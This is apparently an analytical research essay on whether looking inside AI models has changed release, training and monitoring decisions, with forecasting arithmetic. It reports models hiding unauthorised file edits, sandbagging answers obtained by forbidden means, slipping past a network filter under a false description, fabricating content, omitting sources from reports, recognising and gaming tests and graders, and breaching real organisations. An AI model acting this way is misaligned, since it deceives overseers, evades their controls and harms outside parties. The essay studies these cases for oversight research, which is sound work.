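If a is 0.29, the tests would show 71 percent of the true rate, so the developer should multiply the observed rate by about 1.4. That correction is small compared with the other uncertainties. If a were 0.9, the developer would have to multiply by ten.

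Anthropic's later work on Mythos 5 shows that suspicion is more common in some kinds of scenario than in others, whereas the calculation assumes it is equally common in all of them. The researchers had another model rate each audit scenario from one to ten for how suspicious it looked, and every measure of test recognition rose with the rating. The highest-rated scenarios included one in which a previous copy of the model had left a note on how to defeat the machine's security. Misconduct would also matter most in these scenarios. In the worst case, the situations in which a model would otherwise misbehave are exactly the 29 percent that look like tests, so the tests would show nothing wrong.

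The number also depends on how researchers measure it. For Mythos 5, they took 300 tokens from each transcript, had a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates activations into English, describe the activations, and counted how many descriptions mentioned a test. They also applied probes and afterwards asked the model how likely it was that the session had been a test. On audits that started from real sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the probe scores were close to those from ordinary use, but the other two measures were clearly higher than in ordinary use. Across all the audits, the three measures agreed only weakly. Anthropic thinks they may capture different kinds of awareness, or some may be noisy.

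Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 later in 2026 even though both said unusually often that they suspected they were being tested, which anyone could see without looking inside the models. If a developer releases a model that openly voices this suspicion, finding hidden suspicion inside a model seems unlikely, by itself, to stop a release.

### Did the model know it was breaking the rules?

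Before Anthropic finished training Mythos Preview, its staff used early versions for their own work and recorded a few dozen significant incidents. In one, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then made sure the edits wouldn't appear in the change history. In another, it obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method and reasoned that the answer it submitted shouldn't be too accurate. Cover-ups of this kind occurred in fewer than 0.001 percent of interactions.

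When Anthropic examined the activations from these episodes, it found components associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. It concluded that these versions were aware that their actions were deceptive, even where the text was ambiguous. The conclusion is plausible, but the internal evidence can't have added much to the estimation case, since the model had already written that it intended to hide something. The edits missing from the change history are also hard to explain innocently. Anthropic writes that it adjusted the training several times with these behaviours in mind, but an engineer who had seen only the logs would probably have wanted the same adjustments.

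The incidents also show that examining a model's internals can fail to reveal a danger. Interpretability researchers joined colleagues from alignment and security in a 24-hour review before the model's first wide internal use. They ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel while the company kept the model out of its agentic tools. The model passed, and staff got access on 24 February 2026. Anthropic admits that it was not aware of the level of risk then. It blames much of this on automated audits that struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the trouble occurred. No method can detect a fault in the activations unless someone tests the model in a situation that triggers it.

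With Mythos 5, Anthropic made this kind of investigation routine. Probes picked out transcripts, and an AI investigator built on Claude then used an NLA to look for places where descriptions of the model's internals disagreed with its stated reasoning. In one audit, the model needed figures from a public web page, but its instructions forbade internet access and a filter had blocked its first attempt. In its visible reasoning, the model described its next command as a check on whether the network was reachable. The command broke the web address into fragments, which got it past the filter, and the NLA described the fragments as a trick to bypass the filter.

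A reviewer who read that command would suspect the same thing. The internal evidence matters more in another case, where the model described in detail an image that nobody had supplied. It had written no reasoning beforehand, and its answer showed no sign of confusion. The model might have mistaken the placeholder for a picture, or it might have knowingly made up the description. The NLA repeatedly described the text as a fabrication, which favours the second explanation. An engineer would address the first by improving the handling of missing images and the second by training the model to be honest.

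Anthropic warns that the NLA can hallucinate, and that its descriptions show which ideas the model associates with a situation, not whether it reasons about them or acts on them. In one session, an auditor used a mock ritual to invite the model to let go of its safety training, then asked whether it would consent to retraining. The model declined and disavowed sabotage, but the NLA's descriptions included thoughts of sabotage and of the company as an adversary. The whole conversation was about the model's autonomy, so the NLA may have picked up that theme. Anthropic found no matching resistance in the model's behaviour.

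In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The disclosure made what the model "knew" a public question. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic attributed the incidents to the configuration and said they were not evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes the letter in a list of complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and notes that Anthropic later walked it back.

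Internal evidence could help to settle a claim about goals. Researchers could check whether the models represented their targets as real companies or as props in an exercise, and whether components for rule-breaking were active when they got in. The public argument over the letter does not seem to have included such a check. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face the same month, also relied on visible evidence, as its title indicates. METR found that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked. Investigators can infer a motive like that from messages and written reasoning as long as agents keep writing their motives down.

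Nanda thinks this is a promising role for interpretability. He imagines a company that catches a model planting a serious security flaw in the company's monitoring code. The model may only have been confused, and the company won't respond properly unless somebody can make a rigorous case for what happened and why it matters. If he is right, the value of internal evidence will depend on whether it persuades people who would otherwise attribute the incident to a bug.

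### Changes to training

Anthropic's best evidence that internal findings changed a model is one sentence in the Mythos 5 card, where Anthropic writes that it sometimes addressed training issues that its monitoring had found. For this monitoring, researchers trained probes for problems they had specified in advance, including dishonesty and reward hacking, and ran them on every transcript during most of the training that followed the model's initial training on text. Claude grouped and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and people read the worst.

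If that sentence is accurate, this use of probes passes the counterfactual test at least some of the time, because someone saw a probe score, read a transcript, found a problem and changed something. But the sentence doesn't identify the issues or give a count, and another monitor might have found them a week later. The company never used the probe scores themselves as a training signal, so it did not directly train the model to satisfy the probes.

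The probes also detected behavior they weren't designed to detect. A probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model, while working on a programming task, had found the finished solution in the project's history. The model used the solution, justified its choices as good engineering, and left the source out of its report. Because this detection involved luck, it is hard to predict what the method will catch next time.

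The card describes at length one internal finding that did not change the training. In some coding tasks used for training, another AI model grades the result, and researchers worried that the model in training was learning to please the grader. They tested an earlier version of Mythos 5. In each transcript they sampled 50 tokens, used the NLA to describe the activations, and asked Claude to judge whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. They distinguished a passive belief that the work would be graded from an attempt to exploit the grading. Both were common mainly in tasks that the company had classed as easy to exploit, and both became more common as training went on. A monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer transcripts.

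When the researchers then used steering to inhibit this awareness, the model was less likely to flag trivial choices as judgement calls, draw attention to its good conduct, or declare that it was following instructions. The grader also gave it a lower score. The content of its solutions hardly changed, and the researchers saw no serious increase in misconduct. Anthropic reports making no change to its training in direct response to these concerns.

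Internal evidence seems to have first raised a concern and then eased it. Without the NLA, the researchers would have noticed much less of the problem and had less reason to consider a change. If they had seen the awareness but not used steering, they might have feared the worst and redesigned the tasks. The training probably ended up as it would have if nobody had looked, but the people in charge had a better reason for leaving it alone. They also learned that they could reduce the same habits by rewriting the prompts to look more like real use, which requires no access to activations.

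The researchers also tried to measure awareness of the grader with SAEs, but couldn't. They suspect that their SAEs lacked the right components or that their way of interpreting components wasn't good enough. Anthropic reported this failure in a document that accompanied a product launch, which is some reason to trust the rest of the account.

### Probes in everyday monitoring

Probes have had a clearer effect on monitoring, because a probe reuses numbers the model already computes and so adds little computation. Google DeepMind researchers reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that their work had informed the use of probes to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. They found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, and that the best arrangement paired a probe with a language model that checks doubtful cases. Anthropic researchers described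 a similar combination of probes and other classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

Suppose a company has a million conversations to check, and a language model costs one cent per conversation while a probe costs a hundredth of a cent. Checking everything with the language model would cost $10,000. Running the probe on everything would cost $100, and if it flags 2 percent, checking those 20,000 conversations with the language model would cost another $200. Even if the probe misses a fifth of the harmful conversations, the two together can find up to 80 percent of them for $300. For the same money, the language model alone could check 30,000 conversations chosen at random and would find about 3 percent of the harmful ones.

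Without probes, the company would have to spend far more on monitoring or check far less. This meets the counterfactual test better than anything in the record on releases. But requests for help with a cyberattack are an easy kind of fault to detect, so catching them is weak evidence that probes will also catch a hidden goal.

### Large decisions that rested on other evidence

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available and gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive work. The main reason was that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. By Anthropic's own measures, it was the best aligned model the company had released, but it also probably posed the greatest alignment risk, since more capable models get harder jobs and less supervision. The evidence of deception from the model's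 internals came from earlier versions. The company would almost certainly have made the same decision without examining activations, because the model would still have had the same hacking skill.

Less than three months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request in a high-risk area, an older and weaker model takes over. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so any fault inside one is also inside the other, yet Anthropic offers Fable 5 to everybody and Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. The difference between those decisions comes from what the model can do and how well the classifiers block it, and can't come from anything researchers found in the activations.

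On alignment, Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, relies on the automated assessment, which found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic released the model with a less flattering finding disclosed to customers in the system card's summary. It reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that its internals indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive.

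Some important decisions rest on evidence much less technical than a probe. For Opus 4.6, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher. Scores below certain benchmark thresholds would have ruled this out, but the model had roughly reached them. They therefore relied mainly on people's impressions of the model and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could do the job. A survey that small can be wrong, but it was directly about the question the executives had to decide.

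OpenAI's clearest decision to hold back a model came in September. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says the company dropped a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. A developer can see this kind of fault by reading what an agent did. OpenAI also uses activation probes, so evidence from inside the model may have played a part, but the behaviour would have been reason enough on its own.

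Interpretability can still help after a decision of this kind, when engineers have to find out why the model exceeded its limits and whether retraining fixed the problem. The Mythos 5 card includes an example of a lead it can provide. The model was told to search a collection of papers exhaustively but stopped after one search, with 2.43 million tokens left in its budget. The NLA output described a concern that the budget was running out. If that reading is right, an engineer might fix the fault by changing how the remaining budget appears to the model. Testing this would take an afternoon and would show whether the change works even if the reading is wrong.

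### Two research teams change course

Nanda says he spent most of 2024 working on SAEs at Google DeepMind. For the first half of the year, his team tried to improve the method's own scores, such as how accurately an SAE rebuilt the activations, and he thinks they learned little. They made progress once they asked what SAEs were useful for. They found that SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but that simpler methods were better for known concepts.

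In late 2025 he announced that the team would work differently. It now starts from something that would matter for the safety of very advanced AI, such as making a model believe that nobody is testing it, and picks a related task that researchers can measure on current models. Team members may follow their curiosity for about two weeks, then must show on an objective task that they have found something true and useful, or try something else.

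Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar shift towards work with near-term effects on safety, as Lindsey explained on 3 December 2026. Outsiders had noticed similar disappointments. Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams had mapped the components of the same model and reported different results, and that methods that worked on very simple models had failed on real ones.

These decisions pass the counterfactual test, but they don't reflect well on the field, because researchers redirected their own work after seeing how little the older approach had achieved in practice. They also make the past a less reliable guide to the next few years. Teams that set out to affect a release should have a better chance of doing so than a team that spent 2024 improving reconstruction scores, which had little. But Nanda acknowledges that curiosity-driven research is sometimes extremely valuable,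 and a field that demands results within months may abandon a slow method that would eventually have worked.

The change also makes the record harder to assess. Nanda wants his team to use its general skill at investigating models, even when the work doesn't involve internals. He says team members have been finding odd behaviour in the transcripts from Gemini 3's reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. If they trace an odd behaviour to its cause by changing prompts and comparing outputs, the interpretability team will have succeeded without producing evidence about the value of looking inside models.

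### The record by type of decision

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic chose what to examine, used its own models to sort and investigate the transcripts and grade the results, and then wrote the account. It has reasons to present its methods as useful and its findings as manageable. Both incentives apply to its *Sabotage Risk Report*, which puts the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 at "very low but not negligible". Interpretability is one of several kinds of evidence in the report in which the company found no sign of dangerous, consistent goals. Anthropic says that no single part of the argument is enough on its own. It also describes the internal investigation of its recent models as limited and says it finds the results reassuring.

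Outsiders have corrected the method at least once. Aranguri and Bloom, in work published by Goodfire, found that steering a model with the direction that contrasts tests with conversation may also make it friendlier and more conversational, which would make the results harder to interpret. Anthropic confirmed this in some of its own experiments and now compares several directions. Goodfire's researchers could make this correction because they could run similar experiments themselves, but they could not have checked whether Anthropic had fixed a training problem that a probe had found.

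The table rates the evidence that looking inside changed each type of decision.

| Type of decision | Best-documented case | Would it have differed without internal evidence? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after steering produced modest changes in behaviour | Probably not; capabilities and safeguards explain the terms | No clear case of an effect |
| Training change | Problems that probes found during the training of Mythos 5 | Probably, some of the time | Moderate to weak: the developer's word, with no named example |
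| Monitoring | Probes against misuse in Gemini; OpenAI's checks on its agents | Yes, since probes make it affordable to check far more | Fairly strong, for harms people can already describe |
| Investigation | Repeating tests with awareness suppressed, from Sonnet 4.5 onwards | Yes for the test method; less clear for the Mythos Preview cover-ups | Strong for the method, weak for what followed |
| Public claim | The statement that Mythos 5 shows awareness of breaking rules | Yes, since behaviour alone would not support it as well | Strong that the claim changed, weaker that it is accurate |

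## How much weight should the older record get in a forecast?

Forecasters have few close cases for judging whether interpretability will affect the next frontier release, and most of those come from one developer's own reports. The record from credit and medicine is longer and includes randomised trials, but researchers disagree about whether it is evidence about frontier models at all.

### One record or two

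Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott treat the failures of older methods as evidence against the newer ones. Their 2025 essay in AI Frontiers responds to Amodei, who hopes that researchers will build an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. They argue that no short explanation can capture a huge model, and they list five lines of work that raised hopes and then disappointed: feature visualisations, saliency maps, the study of single neurons in BERT, the Chinchilla study and SAEs. Feature visualisations are images that show what a neuron responds to. Some neurons seemed to respond to one thing, such as whiskers, but many respond to several unrelated things, and images that are not hand-picked are often abstract and strange. The essay concludes that the returns on this research have been close to zero and that funders should cut it back and plan as if it will fail.

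Hendrycks and Hiscott chose these five examples because the results were disappointing, so the list can't show how often such work fails. They also left out their own preferred method, representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. They credit it with making models more honest and harder to attack. Kästner and Crook class it as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour. A forecaster who accepts that classification would count five failures in six cases instead of five in five. A few months after the essay appeared, Anthropic used a similar technique to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from treating its tests as tests.

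Defenders of the field also point to its youth. In the forum debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, even a sceptic who thought the work far from useful granted that a method can become useful by slowly getting more powerful. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call it premature to discount the field when the models it studies have existed in their current form for only about five years. This is a fair reply to a verdict delivered in 2025, but people could repeat it for decades. It would be more convincing if defenders gave a date by which they expect results.

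Orgad and colleagues define an action much as the strict test does, as a decision that people would not otherwise have made, but they include decisions outside safety. They report that research on induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in its text, directly influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the usual architecture. This is a clear case of interpretability changing how people build models, but it doesn't count for a forecaster who cares only about releases. They also cite a 2024 analysis which found that most citations of interpretability papers don't credit them with a change to training, architecture or evaluation.

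Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, question whether mechanistic interpretability is as separate from earlier work as its name suggests. Chris Olah, who led the early work on neurons in image models, coined the term to distinguish that work from saliency maps, which were attracting growing criticism. The distinction made sense for image models, but when the newcomers moved to language models, they met researchers who had already spent years on probes, attention patterns and single neurons. Many of the newcomers repeated earlier findings and arguments, and some took up saliency-style attribution again. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that people sometimes use "mechanistic" to describe who wrote a paper rather than its methods.

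Some of the old mistakes also came back. Many early probes appeared to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model's representations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title alludes to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, collects such failures for saliency maps, probes and causal methods. It also proves that existing methods of one causal kind can, in general, produce explanations even for random networks. This is the best evidence for pooling the records, because a method that explains a random network can mislead auditors as well as radiologists.

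This argument for pooling has a limit, however. Saphra and Wiegreffe compare two groups of researchers who study language models, and neither group was advising a lender or a hospital. Their history supports combining the evidence on whether a method reveals what a model computes, but it has no bearing on whether a developer's executives will act on a finding more readily than a clinician does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace SAEs back to 1990s research on sparse coding in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey that Saphra co-wrote. They treat the whole field as one long history, but still consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can handle the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

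Kästner and Crook argue for keeping the two records separate. In their account, ordinary XAI matches one method to one situation, so its results stay disconnected, while mechanistic researchers combine many methods to find out how the whole system is organised. Their main example is a group of neurons that detects curves in an image model called InceptionV1. The group spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters. The researchers traced its connections, then used artificial images to check that it responded to curves in general and not just to particular curved objects. Finally, one of them used the explanation to set the weights of a replacement by hand. The replacement responded very much like the original, which would have been unlikely if the explanation were wrong.

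Few heat maps have passed a test that hard. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the same standard to define the field, which they limit to causal explanations that someone could prove false. Even the critics of XAI accept some separation between explanations meant to win users' trust and the technical study of models. Afroogh and colleagues judge the record of such explanations to be poor, but they keep the technical study as one of four directions for future research.

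But the curve detector was not a fault, and nobody's decision depended on it. Kästner and Crook also define mechanistic work by how researchers coordinate their methods, not by which methods they use, and researchers have done coordinated work with the older tools. DeGrave's team, for example, checked its heat maps by swapping the markers on chest X-rays. That study has more in common with Anthropic's steering of Mythos 5 than with a trial in which clinicians glance at a heat map. A method's age matters less to a forecast than whether its users can test an interpretation before relying on it.

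### Few close cases, many distant ones

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* describes reference class forecasting as estimating the chance of an event from how often similar events happened in similar situations. It is hard to decide what counts as similar. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek points out that the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it, and argues that nearly every interpretation of probability has a version of this problem.

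The closest comparison for the next frontier release might be the six Claude models, from Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5, for which Anthropic measured or suppressed test recognition. Internal evidence did not clearly change the release of any of them. If a forecaster starts by treating every rate as equally likely, zero changes in six cases gives an estimated chance of (0 + 1) / (6 + 2), or about 13 percent, that it will change the next one. That estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. The six cases also come from one company using related methods, so they provide less information than six independent cases would.

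A forecaster can get more cases by adding hospital trials and credit models to the reference class, but none of them is a frontier model release. Base rates are most reliable when the new case resembles the old ones at least as much as they resemble one another, but a frontier release differs from a pneumonia diagnosis far more than one diagnosis differs from another.

According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, choosing a reference class is easier when making many predictions at once, although statistics alone can't settle a single case. A lender with 80,000 applicants can try several ways of grouping them and keep the one that best predicts repayment, but someone forecasting a single model release can't test groupings this way.

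### Counting an older case as part of a new one

Statisticians who run drug trials often have a small new trial and larger old ones that don't quite match it. In 2000 Ibrahim and Chen proposed a compromise called the power prior, which uses the old data at a discount. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, a tutorial that Ibrahim co-wrote, give it as

prior for θ ∝ L(θ | old data)ʷ × π₀(θ)

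Here, θ would be the unknown chance that looking inside a model changes a decision. L measures how well each possible value of θ fits the old data, π₀ is the forecaster's belief before seeing any data, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The forecaster counts n old cases as roughly w × n new ones, ignoring the old data when w is 0 and treating old and new cases equally when w is 1. Chen and colleagues quote FDA guidance that allows analysts to give earlier data less weight, and warn that old data can bias the result if they conflict with the new data.

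With simple counts the method needs only arithmetic. *Hi3+3* (2020), a design for trials that look for a safe dose, applies it to counts of patients. If k of n frontier cases changed a decision, k₀ of n₀ older cases did, and the forecaster starts with a uniform prior (every rate equally likely), then

estimate = (1 + k + w k₀) / (2 + n + w n₀)

Take invented figures of 2 changed decisions in 20 older cases and 3 in 8 frontier cases.

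| Weight w | The 20 older cases count as | Estimated rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The cases are the same in every row, so the spread from 0.20 to 0.40 comes entirely from w. Someone who agrees with Hendrycks and Hiscott would choose a weight near 1, and someone who agrees with Kästner and Crook would choose one near 0. The formula can't determine who is right, but it shows how much their disagreement changes the estimate. Full weight also gives the most precise estimate, with half the standard deviation of the estimate that ignores the older cases. That precision is justified only if a loan refusal is as informative as a frontier audit.

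Some versions of the method estimate w from the data, but eight frontier cases are too few for this. Before seeing them, a forecaster would have given the actual result, 3 changes in 8, a probability of 0.11 with w at 0, 0.13 with w at 0.25 and 0.08 with w at 1. These probabilities are too close to favour any weight strongly. More cases could show that pooling is a mistake, but couldn't fully confirm that it is right. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) proves that, in typical settings with counts like these, the estimated weight can move towards 0 as data accumulate if the records conflict, but never concentrates at 1 if they agree.

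Ibrahim and Chen meant the weight on the older data to reflect how much the old and new data differ. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) says that how much to borrow from the older data has been an open question from the start, and derives an answer for one way of scoring predictions. That answer requires knowing how far apart the two underlying rates are, which the people arguing about interpretability can't agree on.

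Missing cases can matter more than the choice of weight. If developers had run ten more frontier inspections that changed nothing and never published them, the three estimates would fall to 0.15, 0.18 and 0.20. The bottom row would fall most because it uses only frontier cases. Unpublished inspections that did change something would raise the estimates. A forecaster would do better to ask a developer how many inspections it ran than to keep refining w.

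The weight also matters little once there are enough frontier cases. If decisions changed in 300 of 800 frontier cases, the estimate would be 0.37 with the older record at full weight (w = 1) and 0.38 without it (w = 0).

### Why one discount is too crude

If we use a single weight w, we assume the older record is equally relevant to every step between a fault and a changed decision. In credit, lenders have a legal duty to explain their decisions, and the reader of an explanation can change little. Neither is true of a frontier developer, but a single weight would carry both features over to the forecast equally.

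Statisticians facing the same difficulty use more than one weight. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) covers methods that weight each old source separately, which here would let a forecaster trust the hospital trials more than the credit studies. *Hi3+3* sets a weight for each dose. *Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data* (2025) mentions partial-borrowing versions, in which the old data inform only some parts of a model.

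The five links can do this for decisions about AI. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each assumes that the links above it held. A case is one model for the inspection and one conversation for the monitor, which looks for requests for help with cyberattacks.

| Link | Differences that alter it | Inspection before release | Deployed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone looks | Legal compulsion | 0.8 | 1 |
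| A fault exists | Kind of fault | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| The method shows it | Scale, adversarial pressure, kind of fault | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The result reaches someone with authority | Who holds the decision | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| That person acts, and would not have otherwise | Who holds the decision | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| All five | | 0.011 | 0.00065 |

By this estimate, an inspection changes about one release in 89. The monitor changes a decision in about one conversation in 1,500, so it looks far less useful per case. But a company that handles a million conversations would block or restrict about 650 harmful ones that it would otherwise have missed, usually through a rule that someone at the company wrote rather than a person's decision in each case. Combining the two kinds of case into one success rate would hide this.

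The table shows how much each difference could change the forecast for an inspection. A law that made every developer inspect its models would raise the top figure from 0.8 to 1, but the total only from 1.1 to 1.4 percent. If the method were half as likely to show the fault, because models are larger or recognise tests, the total would also halve. Changes to who decides, and how, could have a larger effect. If the advance commitments that Konrad and colleagues propose raised the last two links to 0.9 and 0.6, the total would triple to about 3.5 percent. The kind of fault affects the forecast in two ways, because a hidden objective may be both rarer than a shortcut and harder to recognise.

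Multiplying average probabilities can mislead when the links depend on each other. Suppose half of all faults are obvious and half are hidden. The method shows 70 percent of the obvious faults, but someone would have acted on 90 percent of those without it. It shows only 10 percent of the hidden faults, but nobody would have acted on 70 percent of those without it. Averaging each link separately gives 0.4 and 0.4, for a product of 0.16, but the true figure is 0.07 for both kinds of fault. Internal evidence tends to be clearest where other evidence would have been enough, as with the Mythos Preview cover-ups, so a forecaster who multiplies the averages will usually get too high a figure.

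The older record deserves very different weights at different links in this chain. It is almost useless for forecasting whether anyone looks, because American lenders have to. For forecasting whether a fault exists, it is relevant to familiar faults such as leaked data but has little bearing on hidden objectives. It deserves the most weight at the third link, wherever a person has to interpret the method's output, because data scientists misread evidence in front of them and so did the AI agents in *AuditBench*. It should count for less with a probe, because the user can measure how often the probe's score is right.

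For the last two links, the record of bank validators and engineers who debug models deserves far more weight than that of the clinicians in the trials. But there are no published counts of the models they changed, so even a forecaster who weights their record heavily has almost no cases to apply that weight to.

A forecast about the monitor needs the older record least. Its operator can stage harmful requests, count how many the monitor catches, and have a usable estimate within weeks. Forecasts about release decisions will depend on judgement and distant cases for much longer, because each developer makes only a few such decisions a year.
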